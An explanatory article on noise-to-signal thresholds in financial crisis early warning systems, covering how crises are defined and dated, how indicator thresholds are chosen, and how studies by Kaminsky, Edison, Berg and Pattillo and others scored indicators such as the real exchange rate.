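# Noise-to-signal thresholds in financial crisis early warning systems

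## What a crisis warning system does

An early warning system for financial crises combines a precise definition of a crisis with a rule for turning economic data into alarms about future ones. Economists began working seriously on these systems in the 1990s, as currencies collapsed in Europe, then Latin America, then Asia. By 2000, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was using one informally to brief its management, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs had its own. Much of this work builds on the signals approach, which Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998). This approach tracks indicators, such as export growth or a central bank's holdings of foreign currency, and sets a threshold for each. An indicator beyond its threshold counts as a signal that a currency crisis may come within the next 24 months, a period called the crisis window.

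The first problem is the number of alarming readings. Edison (2000), at the US Federal Reserve, rebuilt the system in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and expanded it to 28 countries and 21 indicators. Complete data would give 588 readings a month, though hers had gaps. Her thresholds marked off the most extreme 10 to 20 percent of each country's own history, so about 60 to 120 of those readings would exceed them in an average month. The same 28 countries had 94 currency crises between 1970 and 1999, or about three a year. An official deciding which country to send a team to, or which finance minister to call, would therefore see dozens of warnings in an average month, most of them not followed by a crisis.

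### The crises in question

In a currency crisis, investors sell a country's currency in bulk because they expect it to fall. The currency then falls sharply, or the authorities defend it by spending foreign reserves, raising interest rates steeply or restricting the movement of money across the border. In a banking crisis, runs and failures spread until banks stop paying out deposits or the government provides large-scale funding to prevent that. In a sovereign debt crisis, a government cannot or will not pay what it owes. It can also escape domestic debts by letting inflation reduce their real value. These descriptions follow *Financial Crises*, a survey for the IMF by Claessens and Kose. A working warning system needs more precise definitions, with cut-offs and dates, and researchers disagree about those.

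The literature focuses mainly on three crises. Mexico devalued the peso on December 20, 1994, lost more than $4 billion of reserves on December 21 and let the currency float on December 22, according to *Mexico's Financial Crisis* (1996) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Thailand's devaluation of July 2, 1997 started a crisis that spread to Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines and brought South Korea close to default, according to Carson and Clark's *Asian Financial Crisis*. In the global crisis of 2008, a downturn in US housing spread through the world's banking systems and left many banks dependent on government support. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Global Financial Crisis* dates that crisis from mid-2007 to early 2009.

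The kinds overlap. Thailand had a currency crisis and a banking crisis at once.

All types of financial crisis are uncommon. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2020) lists 151 banking crises, 236 currency crises and at least 75 sovereign debt crises worldwide from 1970 to 2017. That is about three banking crises a year, with roughly 2% of countries entering one in an average year. But crises come in waves, separated by quiet stretches like the mid-2000s.

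### Four outcomes

Scoring a warning system means checking, for every observation (one country in one month, say), whether the system issued a signal and whether a crisis began within the window. Each observation then falls into one of four cells, labelled A to D in the literature. The numbers here are invented and cover 1,000 observations.

| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
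| Signal | A = 30 | B = 95 | 125 |
| No signal | C = 20 | D = 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A holds the good signals and B the false ones. C holds the missed crises, and D the months in which the system was silent and rightly so. Four rates come out of the table:

- The hit rate is A/(A+C), the good signals as a share of all pre-crisis observations. Here it is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent.
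- The false alarm rate is B/(B+D), the false signals as a share of all tranquil observations: 95 out of 950, or 10 percent.
- The share of alarms that are false is B/(A+B): 95 out of 125, or 76 percent.
- The base rate is (A+C)/(A+B+C+D), the share of all observations that a crisis follows: 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent.

People often confuse the second rate with the third. Both count the same 95 false signals, but the second divides them by the 950 tranquil months and the third by the 125 alarms. In this table the false alarm rate is 10 percent, even though about three in four alarms are wrong. A minister who hears only the 10 percent figure will probably conclude that nine alarms in ten are right. Tranquil months outnumber pre-crisis months nineteen to one, so false signals in 10 percent of tranquil months outnumber correct signals in 60 percent of pre-crisis months.

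If the base rate rises to 20 percent and the system stays the same, 200 observations precede a crisis and 800 do not. The same two rates then give 120 good signals and 80 false ones, so the share of alarms that are false drops to 40 percent. This drop occurs only because crises are more common.

In general, with a hit rate h, a false alarm rate f and a base rate p, the share of alarms that are false is

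f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + hp].

The same relation is easier to use in odds form, where the odds of a crisis after a signal equal the odds beforehand multiplied by h/f. In the table, the odds beforehand are 1 to 19 and h/f is 6, so a signal raises the odds to 6 to 19. The probability of a crisis therefore rises almost fivefold, from 5 to 24 percent, even though about three in four signals are false alarms. Chui (2002), in *Leading indicators of balance-of-payments crises*, a review for the Bank of England, treats an indicator as worth having only if A/(A+B), the probability of a crisis given a signal, is higher than the base rate.

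Real systems look much like the invented one. In *The Challenges of Predicting Economic Crises*, Berg and Pattillo (2000) report tests of four models, and more than half of each model's alarms were false. Edison reran the original signals approach on its 20 countries. Her best indicator was the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices at home and abroad) measured against its trend, and a crisis followed 59 percent of its signals. A crisis followed 8 percent of the signals from her worst indicator, the ratio of banks' lending rates to their deposit rates.

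She attributes the many false alarms in her enlarged system largely to the fact that most observations come from non-crisis periods, but most of the indicators were also weak. Her rerun had 70 crises. With a 24-month window for each, they account for at most 1,680 pre-crisis months, a little over a quarter of all the months in the sample. That base rate is high, partly because the window is long and partly because a country usually has to have had a crisis to be included in such a study. At that base rate, half of an indicator's signals would be correct if its hit rate were somewhat more than two and a half times its false alarm rate. In the figures Chui tabulates from her rerun, the real exchange rate easily exceeded that ratio, but no other indicator had a hit rate even twice its false alarm rate. A system that monitored every country in the world for a banking crisis within the next year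 would have a base rate of about 2 percent, and would need far better indicators to do equally well.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the official thinks 20 missed crises out of 50 is too many and relaxes the threshold, so that milder readings also set off an alarm. The hit rate might rise to 80 percent and the false alarm rate to 30 percent. The system now misses only 10 of the 50 pre-crisis observations, but it raises 325 alarms instead of 125, and 285 of them are false. Suppose instead that the official wants fewer trips wasted on false alarms and tightens the threshold until the false alarm rate falls to 2 percent and the hit rate to 30 percent. The system then raises 34 alarms, 19 of them false, and misses 35 of the 50 pre-crisis observations.

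Every threshold involves a trade-off between missed crises and false alarms, because an indicator's readings before crises overlap with its readings in quiet times. Exports sometimes fall by a tenth without a crisis following, and crises sometimes arrive while exports are growing well. If the readings didn't overlap, a threshold set between them would catch every crisis and raise no false alarms. Where they do overlap, relaxing the threshold to catch more crises also raises more false alarms, and tightening it to reduce false alarms misses more crises. To reduce both errors at once, officials need a better indicator or a better way of combining several.

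A strict threshold also limits the hit rate, however good the indicator is. Edison works through the arithmetic for a country with 300 months of data and four crises. Counting the 24 months before each crisis gives 96 pre-crisis months. If only the most extreme tenth of readings count as signals, there are 30 signals, and even if all of them fall before a crisis, the hit rate is only 31 percent. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the hit rate counts months, while an official may need only one good warning per crisis. An indicator that signals in 8 of the 24 months before a crisis has arguably done its job, even though the other 16 months count as misses.

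The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm may waste a few weeks of staff time, or may do much more harm if a government raises interest rates because of it. A crisis can require a large rescue, such as the package for Mexico, which came to as much as $48.8 billion. Edison describes the aim as a balance between many bad signals and many missed crises, but this description doesn't specify how much weight each should get. The signals approach sets the balance by choosing the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate.

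### Vulnerability and timing

Before Mexico's 1994 crisis, US officials recognized that the country was vulnerable but could not predict the timing of the crisis to within a month. By July, Federal Reserve staff had concluded that the peso was probably overvalued. US government analyses between August and December generally agreed, estimating the overvaluation at 5 to 20 percent. At the start of December, Mexico held $12.5 billion in foreign reserves, against $30 billion of short-term, dollar-indexed government notes due during 1995. US officials warned their Mexican counterparts of the risk several times. Yet GAO found that as late as mid-December, analysts and senior officials thought Mexico might reach early 1995 without a devaluation. They also did not foresee how severe the crisis would be.

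Berg and Pattillo note that even currency traders, who had money at stake, did not raise their expectations of a devaluation in the months before the collapse in either Mexico or Thailand.

There is a theoretical reason to expect warning systems to be better at identifying vulnerable countries than at predicting when a crisis will start. In one family of models that Chui reviews, a government with very weak finances cannot hold a fixed exchange rate even without a speculative attack, while one with very strong finances can withstand any attack. Between these extremes, the currency falls only if enough speculators sell, and each speculator's choice depends on what the others seem likely to do. Figures on debt and reserves can show that a country is in this middle range, but they are much less useful for predicting when speculators will sell. Claessens and Kose make the same point about heavily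 indebted financial markets in general, where confidence can collapse at almost any time. Berg and Pattillo's evidence is consistent with this, since some of the models they discuss were better at predicting which countries a crisis would hit hardest than when it would come.

Edison describes the goal of a warning system as finding countries that need closer scrutiny. In a footnote, she contrasts this with the emphasis that other economists, including Berg and Pattillo, had put on prediction, but she calls the distinction essentially a matter of semantics and uses the two descriptions interchangeably. She is right as far as scoring is concerned, because her system counts a signal as false if no crisis follows within 24 months, whether the signal was meant as a prediction or as a call for closer scrutiny.

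The difference between predicting a crisis and diagnosing vulnerability is larger for the person who receives the alarm. A country in danger can escape a crisis through a change of policy or luck, in which case the alarm was a wrong prediction but may still have been a sound diagnosis. The diagnostic reading is more realistic, because everyone is bad at predicting when crises will happen. But its defenders can explain away any false alarm as a vulnerable country that got lucky, and then no number of false alarms would count against the system. A fixed crisis window limits this excuse. Nobody has to name the month, but a signal followed by two years without a crisis counts as a false alarm (cell B).

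## Deciding what counts as a crisis and when it began

To sort observations into the four cells, a researcher needs a dated list of crises, and such lists disagree. In September 1992 Sweden defended its currency by letting the interbank interest rate reach 500 percent, an episode that Kaminsky and Reinhart (1996), in *The Twin Crises*, give as an example of a speculative attack. Edison tried two rules for dating currency crises. One put Sweden's crisis in November 1992 and the other put it in February 1993. Suppose an indicator had crossed its threshold in December 1990. With a 24-month window, that signal is good if the crisis began in November 1992 and false if it began in February 1993.

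Exchange rates and reserves move every month, so researchers have to decide how large a movement counts as a crisis. They choose this threshold, which defines the event to be predicted, before they set any threshold for the indicators. Every hit rate and false alarm rate depends on it.

### The exchange market pressure index

A definition that looked only at the exchange rate would miss every successful defense, so Kaminsky and Reinhart combined depreciation and reserve losses in one index, adapting earlier work on industrial countries. Kaminsky and colleagues used the same kind of index for the signals approach, and Edison's version for each country and month is

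pressure = %Δe − (σₑ/σᵣ) × %Δr

Here e is the price of a dollar (or, for some European countries, a German mark) in local currency, r is the stock of foreign reserves, and σₑ and σᵣ are the standard deviations of their monthly percentage changes. Depreciation and reserve losses both raise the index. The ratio σₑ/σᵣ gives the two parts equal variance, so the more volatile series doesn't dominate.

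In a hypothetical country where σₑ is 2 and σᵣ is 8, the ratio is 0.25. If the dollar's price rises 6 percent in a month and reserves fall 20 percent, the index is 6 + 0.25 × 20 = 11. If the central bank instead holds the exchange rate steady but loses 36 percent of its reserves, the index is 0.25 × 36 = 9.

Kaminsky and colleagues declare a crisis when the index is more than three standard deviations above the country's own mean. If the invented country's index has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3, the threshold is 9.5, so the first month is a crisis and the second is not. Edison used 2.5 standard deviations, which lowers the threshold to 8 and makes both months crises. She chose 2.5 because it gave her more crises and a list closer to the original one. She calls the number somewhat arbitrary, but defends it because the resulting dates follow the accounts of currency turmoil in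 the literature. Researchers therefore trust the formula because it returns the crises they already believed in. That is a reasonable check, but it means the formula mainly keeps the dating consistent across countries and does not provide independent evidence of what happened.

Hyperinflation needs separate treatment. A devaluation of 100 percent is traumatic in a country with low inflation but common in one where prices double every few months. If a country has experienced both conditions, the high-inflation months raise the mean of its index so much that serious crises in other periods fall below the crisis threshold. Kaminsky and Reinhart therefore split such a country's history according to whether inflation over the previous six months exceeded 150 percent and built a separate index for each part, a method they call ad hoc.

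The index also leaves out interest rates, because most developing countries lacked long records of market-set rates. A currency defense that relied on interest rates alone would therefore not show up in the index, which may be why Sweden's crisis is dated to November rather than September.

### A fixed rule for currency crashes

Frankel and Rose (1996), in *Currency crashes in emerging markets*, do not use reserves to define a crash. They define it as a depreciation of at least 25 percent in a year that also exceeds the previous year's depreciation by at least 10 percentage points. They measure changes in logarithms, so 25 percent means that the price of a dollar rises by about 28 percent. The second condition keeps steady depreciation in high-inflation countries from counting as a new crash every year. After a year of 60 percent depreciation, another year at 60 percent would not count, but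 a year at 75 percent would.

They had practical reasons for leaving out failed attacks. Reserve figures are a noisy measure of what a central bank is doing to support its currency. Governments in developing countries may also defend their currencies in ways that are hard to measure, such as controls on money leaving the country. The omission may matter less than expected. Kaminsky and Reinhart built their index to include failed attacks, but found that the crises it identified nearly always coincided with a devaluation, new capital controls or a change of exchange rate regime.

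Frankel and Rose call their 25 percent cut-off "clearly arbitrary" and report that the exact figure made no important difference to their results. But the frequency of the data can matter a great deal. When Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, applied the rule to annual data for 1997, they found no crisis in any Asian country, because the devaluations had come too late in the year. Suppose a dollar costs 100 units of local currency through September and 150 from October on. Its average price for the year is 112.5, so the annual data show a depreciation of 12.5 percent, half of what the rule requires. Edison applied the same rule month by month and found crashes in Thailand in August 1997, Malaysia in October and South Korea in November. Without any 1997 crises in the annual data, Berg and Pattillo could not count the annual model's hits and misses and had to compare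 rankings of countries instead.

### How much the choice changes

Edison compared the competing crisis dates. The table shows how many crises each method finds in six of her countries between January 1970 and April 1995. The middle column covers the same years as the column before it, but she calculated the mean and standard deviation from data through the end of 1999.

| Country | Pressure index, data to April 1995 | Pressure index, data to 1999 | Frankel–Rose rule, monthly |
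|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mexico | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Peru | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Sweden | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Thailand | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Even for Mexico, where the index and the Frankel–Rose rule give the same number of crises, not all the dates match. Only the index identifies a crisis in December 1982, and only the rule identifies one in July 1985.

Malaysia is the most awkward case, with five crises in the data to April 1995 but only one, in July 1997, in the data to 1999. The 1997 collapse raised the mean and standard deviation so much that the five earlier episodes no longer counted as crises. A signal that was good in 1995 thus became a false alarm because of later events. Edison considers this a serious drawback in a method meant for prediction. A fixed cut-off such as Frankel and Rose's avoids the problem, and all the crashes she found with their rule remained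 when she extended the data.

The IMF's *How to Assess Country Risk* (Wiseman, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) instead describes a pressure index with a cut-off at a percentile of all countries' pooled readings. A percentile depends on the order of the readings, not their size, so a single collapse barely moves the cut-off. But a common cut-off will tend to flag more crises in countries whose currencies are always volatile.

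The same definition can also yield different dates when different researchers apply it. Berg and Pattillo applied the three-standard-deviation rule to the original 20 countries and failed to match 14 of the 76 crisis dates. They attributed some of the mismatch to differences in the raw data, since the IMF revises its published statistics and each team had corrected errors separately. The published counts differ too. Kaminsky and Reinhart's 1996 paper lists 71 currency crises and 25 banking crises in those countries. Kaminsky's *Currency and Banking Crises* (2000) lists 76 and 26, though it cites the 1996 paper as the source of the dates.

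These differences also affect the indicators' scores. Kaminsky and colleagues found 12 informative indicators, meaning ones with a noise-to-signal ratio below 1. When Berg and Pattillo reran the analysis, only eight of the 12 met that threshold, and they mention the unmatched crisis dates as one possible reason. They add that dating errors can make a model look worse than it is, because some of its false alarms may have preceded real crises that the definition missed.

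When Edison rescored her indicators against the Frankel–Rose dates, which left 23 countries with at least one crisis, the real exchange rate still had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. Changes in exports, share prices and the ratio of short-term debt to reserves also did well. The definition of a crisis seems to affect how far to trust an alarm more than which indicators to watch.

*Comparing the Performance of Logit and Probit Early Warning Systems* (2014), an IMF working paper on 29 emerging economies, recommends a broad definition that identifies more crises, and accepts a greater risk of false alarms in exchange for earlier detection. A broad definition also gives researchers more cases to learn from. But some of the added episodes will be mild, and a finance minister may not want warnings about them.

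### Dating a banking crisis

Banking crises have no obvious indicator comparable to the exchange rate for currency crises. Deposit withdrawals would work for a traditional bank run, but many modern crises begin with bad loans, and depositors may not withdraw their money until late. Kaminsky and Reinhart considered using asset prices but decided against it, because share prices in emerging markets often swing widely from month to month and there were no stock market data for many of the earlier crises.

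Kaminsky and Reinhart dated banking crises by events. A crisis begins when runs lead to the closure, merger or public takeover of one or more banks, as in Venezuela in 1993. Without runs, it begins when an important bank closes, merges, is taken over by the government or receives large-scale government assistance, provided that this starts a string of similar cases, as in Sweden in 1991. A crisis without runs can therefore be dated only in retrospect, once other cases have followed the first. Kaminsky and Reinhart admit that their dates may be too late, since banks are usually in trouble well before one closes, or too early, since the worst may come afterwards.

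Laeven and Valencia's database, which the IMF uses for its own model of banking crises, requires both significant distress, such as bank runs, losses or liquidations, and significant intervention, such as emergency lending, public recapitalization or nationalization. The intervention requirement screens out minor trouble, but it makes the classification depend partly on politics. If banks in two countries suffer the same losses and only one government steps in, only that country is recorded as having a crisis. A delayed rescue may also delay the recorded start, so a signal that came early enough to be useful could fall outside the window.

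Other economists have tried to reduce this dependence on policy. Baron, Verner and Xiong date crises by the losses of bank shareholders, which can occur without a rescue. This method again relies on noisy share prices, and a researcher must still decide how large a loss counts as a crisis. Romer and Romer grade the severity of financial distress from narrative accounts written at the time. Their scale keeps information that a yes-or-no list loses, but the four-cell table requires a yes or a no, so anyone who scores alarms against the scale must choose a cutoff.

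### The crisis window and the months after a crisis

Once a crisis has a date, the window determines which earlier months count as pre-crisis. Edison describes the choice of 24 months as somewhat arbitrary, though in line with other studies. Cutting the window to 12 months would roughly halve the base rate, and a signal 18 months before a crisis would change from good to false. Berg and Pattillo found that the signals approach did about as well with a 12-month window as with a 24-month one, so its performance doesn't seem to depend on the longer window.

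A long window also makes the newest data unusable for setting thresholds. With a two-year window, someone running the system in April 1997 could score signals only up to April 1995, because it was too soon to know whether a crisis would follow any later signal within the window.

The signals approach also counts the months after a crisis as tranquil unless another crisis is on the way, even though the economy has not yet returned to normal. In every month from May to December 1995, after the peso's collapse, between one and three of Mexico's indicators were beyond their thresholds in Edison's system. All of those signals go into cell B because her pressure index shows no new Mexican crisis in the following two years, although the indicators reflected real distress from the crisis that had already happened.

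Bussière and Fratzscher called the resulting distortion post-crisis bias. Suppose a country has 48 pre-crisis months and 252 others, of which 36 are months of recovery. An indicator signals in half of the pre-crisis months, in 18 of the recovery months and in 18 of the remaining 216. If recovery counts as tranquil, the false alarm rate is 36/252, or 14 percent, and the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.29. Excluding the recovery months lowers the false alarm rate to 18/216, or 8 percent, and the ratio to 0.17. The bias can also make an indicator look better than it is. After a large devaluation a currency is often unusually cheap, so a measure of overvaluation will give no signal during the recovery. Counting those months as tranquil lowers its false alarm rate by adding months it was certain to classify correctly.

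Frankel and Rose avoided the problem by excluding every year within three years of a crash from their tranquil sample. They also dropped 74 crashes that came too close to another one, which left 117. This removes the contaminated months, but it also removes second crises, which do occur. By Edison's index, Mexico had crises in both February and December 1982. Edison thought a correction for the aftermath was worth trying but did not make one because she would have had to recalculate all her noise-to-signal ratios.

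### Counting only the crises that do damage

Researchers can also narrow the definition of a crisis by its consequences. Wiseman and colleagues do this for sudden stops, in which foreign money abruptly stops flowing into a country. Their basic definition requires net private capital inflows to be at least 2 percent of GDP lower than they were both one and two years earlier. They also count some large IMF loans. In 53 emerging economies between 1990 and 2017, this definition gives 183 sudden stops, or 12.3 percent of the observations.

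They then keep only the events with a large fall in growth, defined as a drop relative to its previous five-year average that ranks among the worst tenth of all observations. That leaves 61 events, or 4.1 percent.

The narrower event is closer to what governments fear, but it is only a third as common. At these frequencies, a system with a hit rate of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent would have about 54 percent of its alarms turn out false under the broad definition and about 80 percent under the narrow one. In practice the hit and false alarm rates would also change with the definition, since severe sudden stops may be easier to predict than mild ones. But the narrow definition leaves out 122 episodes in which capital inflows did stop, and a warning issued before one of them counts as a false alarm unless a damaging stop also followed within the window.

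## How the signals approach chooses a threshold

Kaminsky and colleagues fitted their thresholds to monthly data from 1970 to 1995 for 20 countries: nine in Latin America, four in Southeast Asia, and Israel, Turkey, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Spain and Sweden. They chose 15 indicators that had monthly data and that theory suggested might behave unusually before a currency crisis.

Four of the indicators concern trade: exports, imports, the terms of trade (export prices relative to import prices) and the real exchange rate. Three concern money crossing the border: foreign reserves, the ratio of broad money to reserves, and the gap between real interest rates at home and abroad. Broad money, or M2, is roughly cash plus bank deposits, so its ratio to reserves compares what residents could try to change into dollars with what the central bank holds. Another four might reveal a slowdown: output,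 share prices, the real interest rate on deposits, and the ratio of lending rates to deposit rates. The last four are bank deposits, domestic credit relative to GDP, the M2 multiplier (broad money per unit of money issued by the central bank) and "excess" M1, which is the amount of cash and checking deposits beyond what a regression on GDP, inflation and a time trend predicts.

Ten of the 15 indicators enter as percentage changes from the same month a year earlier. Edison explains that this puts countries of very different sizes on one scale and removes seasonal swings, such as the jump in exports after every harvest. The real exchange rate enters as a deviation from its trend, and excess M1 and the three interest rate measures enter as levels.

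Each indicator then goes through the same procedure:

1. Decide which direction is worrying. For exports it is a fall, for domestic credit a rise, and for the real exchange rate an unusually expensive currency.
2. In each country separately, rank all the monthly readings from most to least worrying.
3. Choose a candidate tail, such as the worst 10 percent, and treat every reading in it as a signal.
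4. Compare the signals with the list of crisis dates, sort every month into cells A to D, and add up the cells over all the countries.
5. Calculate the noise-to-signal ratio.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with other tails, and keep the one with the lowest ratio.

The procedure handles one indicator at a time, so the threshold for exports is the same whether reserves are rising or collapsing.

### One percentile, different values

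The chosen percentile is the same in every country, but the reading it corresponds to is not. In Edison's version the thresholds for exports and reserves both fall at the worst 10 percent of readings, which gives these values for three countries:

| Fall over a year that triggers a signal | Thailand | South Korea | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | 4.5% | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| Reserves | 9.2% | 22.2% | 49.5% |

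A 25 percent loss of reserves is therefore a signal in South Korea and Thailand but not in Mexico, where reserves had often fallen by more. Kaminsky defends this with the example of share prices. A 30 percent fall in a year may be ordinary in an emerging economy with a small stock market, but in an industrial country it may mean a bubble has burst. Ranking also lets researchers pool countries whose raw figures are not comparable. They need to pool them because 72 crises across 20 countries average fewer than four per country.

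The alternative is to use the same fixed threshold for every country. Berg and Pattillo mention two that analysts commonly used: a current account deficit above 5 percent of GDP and reserves worth less than three months of imports.

The economists Furman and Stiglitz objected to the percentile thresholds in 1998, after applying the method to the Asian crisis. If a country's indicators have barely moved for decades, even a small currency appreciation ranks among its most extreme readings on record. They argued that this biases the method toward predicting crises in calm countries. Because the Asian crisis countries had been calm, Furman and Stiglitz gave the method little credit for the warnings it produced there.

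Berg and Pattillo found this unconvincing. They replied, with an analogy they credited to Stiglitz, that a doctor looking for signs of illness may well ask whether a patient has lost weight, not how the patient's weight compares with a standard chart. They also treated the question as empirical, and reported that within the period used for fitting, the model did not systematically predict too many crises in the calmer countries.

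The objection has some basis, because with complete data a 10 percent tail gives every country the same number of signals from each indicator, however turbulent its history. If calm countries also had fewer crises, more of their signals would have to be false. Berg and Pattillo's check suggests that this was not a serious problem in their sample, but researchers mostly study countries that have had at least one crisis. A country with no crises would get as many signals as the others, all of them false.

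Pooling also makes one country's signals depend on which other countries are in the sample. When Edison added eight countries, including South Korea, to the original 20, the best percentile changed for some indicators. As a result, a reading in Mexico could become a signal or stop being one.

### Finding the lowest ratio

Descriptions of the method differ on what exactly the search minimizes. Berg and Pattillo describe it as minimizing B/A, the number of false signals per good signal. Edison uses the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate, which some of the literature calls the adjusted ratio. Both lead to the same threshold, because

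[B/(B+D)] / [A/(A+C)] = (B/A) × (A+C)/(B+D).

The last factor is the number of pre-crisis months divided by the number of tranquil months. Moving the threshold shifts months between A and C, or between B and D, but doesn't change either total. The factor is therefore constant in a fixed sample, and the tail with the lowest B/A also has the lowest adjusted ratio.

B/A and the adjusted ratio do differ in size, so a value of 1 means something different for each. An adjusted ratio of 1 means that a signal leaves the probability of a crisis unchanged. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, write that an indicator with an adjusted ratio of 1 gives as many false alarms as good signals, but that would be true of a B/A of 1. In their own results, the interest rate gap has an adjusted ratio of 1.00, and a crisis followed only 26 percent of its signals, so it gave nearly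 three false signals for every good one.

In an invented example, a researcher has 200 months of data, of which 48 precede a crisis and 152 do not. High values of the indicator suggest a coming crisis, so the researcher tries six cutoffs in the upper tail of its distribution.

| Share of readings that count as signals | Good signals (A) | False signals (B) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | B/A | Noise-to-signal ratio |
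|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40% | 27 | 53 | 56% | 35% | 1.96 | 0.62 |
| Top 30% | 23 | 37 | 48% | 24% | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| Top 20% | 18 | 22 | 38% | 14% | 1.22 | 0.39 |
| Top 10% | 11 | 9 | 23% | 6% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Top 5% | 6 | 4 | 13% | 3% | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Top 1% | 1 | 1 | 2% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Multiplying any entry in the B/A column by the constant, 48/152 or 0.316, gives the ratio in the last column. The lowest ratio is 0.21, so the threshold goes at the top 5 percent of readings. Signals at that threshold are correct 6 times in 10, compared with a base rate of 24 percent.

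Tightening the threshold lowers the noise-to-signal ratio whenever it removes a larger share of the false signals than of the good ones. Going from the top 10 percent to the top 5 percent removes 5 of the 9 false signals but only 5 of the 11 good ones, so the ratio falls. Going to the top 1 percent removes 3 of the 4 remaining false signals and 5 of the 6 remaining good ones, so the ratio rises again. Only two signals are then left, so moving a single month across the threshold would change the ratio greatly.

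The result also depends on which tails the researcher tries. Edison tried tails from 10 to 20 percent. For a large majority of the indicators in her rerun, the lowest ratio came at 10 percent, the strictest tail she allowed, so a stricter one might have scored better. Kaminsky says only that she searched "a broad range", but her table of results, which partly reproduces those of 1998, shows the chosen tails. For the original 15 indicators, they run from 6 percent for excess M1 to 20 percent for the ratio of lending to deposit rates, so her search went below Edison's minimum. In the invented example, a search limited to Edison's range would have stopped at the top 10 percent, giving 11 good signals instead of 6, but also 5 more false ones.

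Some later users of the rule have added a condition. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, monitors countries for signs of banking trouble. BIS's *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018) chooses the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that predict at least two thirds of past crises for a red alert, or at least 90 percent for an amber one. A crisis counts as predicted if at least one signal occurred in the three years before it.

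### Which indicators did best

An indicator's lowest noise-to-signal ratio is also the score used to rank it against the others. The table compares the 1998 results with those of two later studies. Berg and Pattillo reran the analysis on the same 20 countries. Reinhart and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original, extended it to 25 countries and 87 currency crises.

| Indicator | 1998 results | Berg and Pattillo, 20 countries | Reinhart and colleagues, 25 countries |
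|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Exports | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Share prices | 0.47 | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Broad money/reserves | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Output | 0.52 | 1.23 | 0.57 |
| Excess M1 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Reserves | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| M2 multiplier | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Domestic credit/GDP | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Terms of trade | 0.77 | 1.42 | 0.74 |
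| Real interest rate | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Interest rate gap with abroad | 0.9 | 1.97 | 1.00 |
| Imports | 1.16 | 1.19 | 0.87 |
| Bank deposits | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.32 |
| Lending rate/deposit rate | 1.69 | 1.44 | 1.32 |

Unlike the rest of the 1998 column, the 0.9 for the interest rate gap comes from Kaminsky's later table, where the indicator's hit rate and false alarm rate both round to 7 percent. Berg and Pattillo's copy of the original results gives 0.77, but that whole row is identical to the row for the real interest rate, which looks like a copying error. An early version of the paper by Kaminsky and colleagues lists the gap among the indicators that the evidence did not support, along with imports, bank deposits and the ratio of lending to deposit rates.

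In the 1998 results, the real exchange rate was by far the best indicator. A crisis was 39 percentage points more likely after one of its signals than in an average month, compared with 20 points for exports, which ranked second, and 6 for the terms of trade. Even so, the real exchange rate gives no signal in most months. In Kaminsky's table, it signals in 27 percent of pre-crisis months and 4 percent of tranquil ones.

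A poor score can have an economic explanation. Before a crisis, banks may raise lending rates relative to deposit rates because their loans are going bad. They may also have to raise deposit rates to stop money leaving the country, which pushes the ratio of lending to deposit rates the other way. Reinhart and colleagues point out that theory is least clear about direction for some of the indicators that scored worst. The 1998 team also had less evidence on this ratio, with data for only 33 crises, compared with 72 for the real exchange rate.

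Reinhart and colleagues found that no indicator moved more than one place when they added five countries. They concluded that the ranking should roughly hold in countries outside the sample. That is generous, because 20 of their 25 countries had produced the original ranking. Berg and Pattillo changed the sample more, dropping the five European countries and adding eight emerging economies. The real exchange rate again came first, at 0.25, and broad money relative to reserves second, at 0.39. But output and share prices, which the original team had ranked near the top, did worse than chance in both of Berg and Pattillo's samples. Edison's rerun matches the original team's results on these two, so the problem may lie in Berg and Pattillo's data. The real exchange rate ranks first in every version, but the order below it depends a good deal on who compiled the data.

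### Combining the signals

Fifteen separate alarms are awkward to use, and Kaminsky proposed four ways of merging them into one index. The simplest counts how many indicators are signalling. Another counts extreme signals twice, and a third also counts any indicator that signalled in the previous eight months. The fourth, which performed best, weights each signal by the inverse of the indicator's noise-to-signal ratio:

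index = S₁/ω₁ + S₂/ω₂ + … + Sₙ/ωₙ

Here S is 1 if the indicator is signalling that month and 0 if it isn't, and ω is its noise-to-signal ratio. The index leaves out indicators with a ratio of 1 or more. With the 1998 ratios, a signal from the real exchange rate adds 1/0.19, or 5.3, and one from exports adds 1/0.42, or 2.4. If only those two are signalling, the index is 7.6.

To turn the index into a probability, Kaminsky calculated the share of past months with an index in the same range that were followed by a crisis within 24 months.

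| Index | Share of months followed by a currency crisis |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 10% |
| 1–2 | 22% |
| 2–3 | 18% |
| 3–4 | 21% |
| 4–5 | 27% |
| 5–7 | 33% |
| 7–9 | 46% |
| 9–12 | 65% |
| 12–15 | 74% |
| Over 15 | 96% |

An index of 7.6 therefore means a 46 percent chance of a crisis, compared with a base rate of 29 percent in her sample. The probability dips slightly between the second and third rows because the figures are raw frequencies. For banking crises, the same method gives probabilities from 3 to 37 percent.

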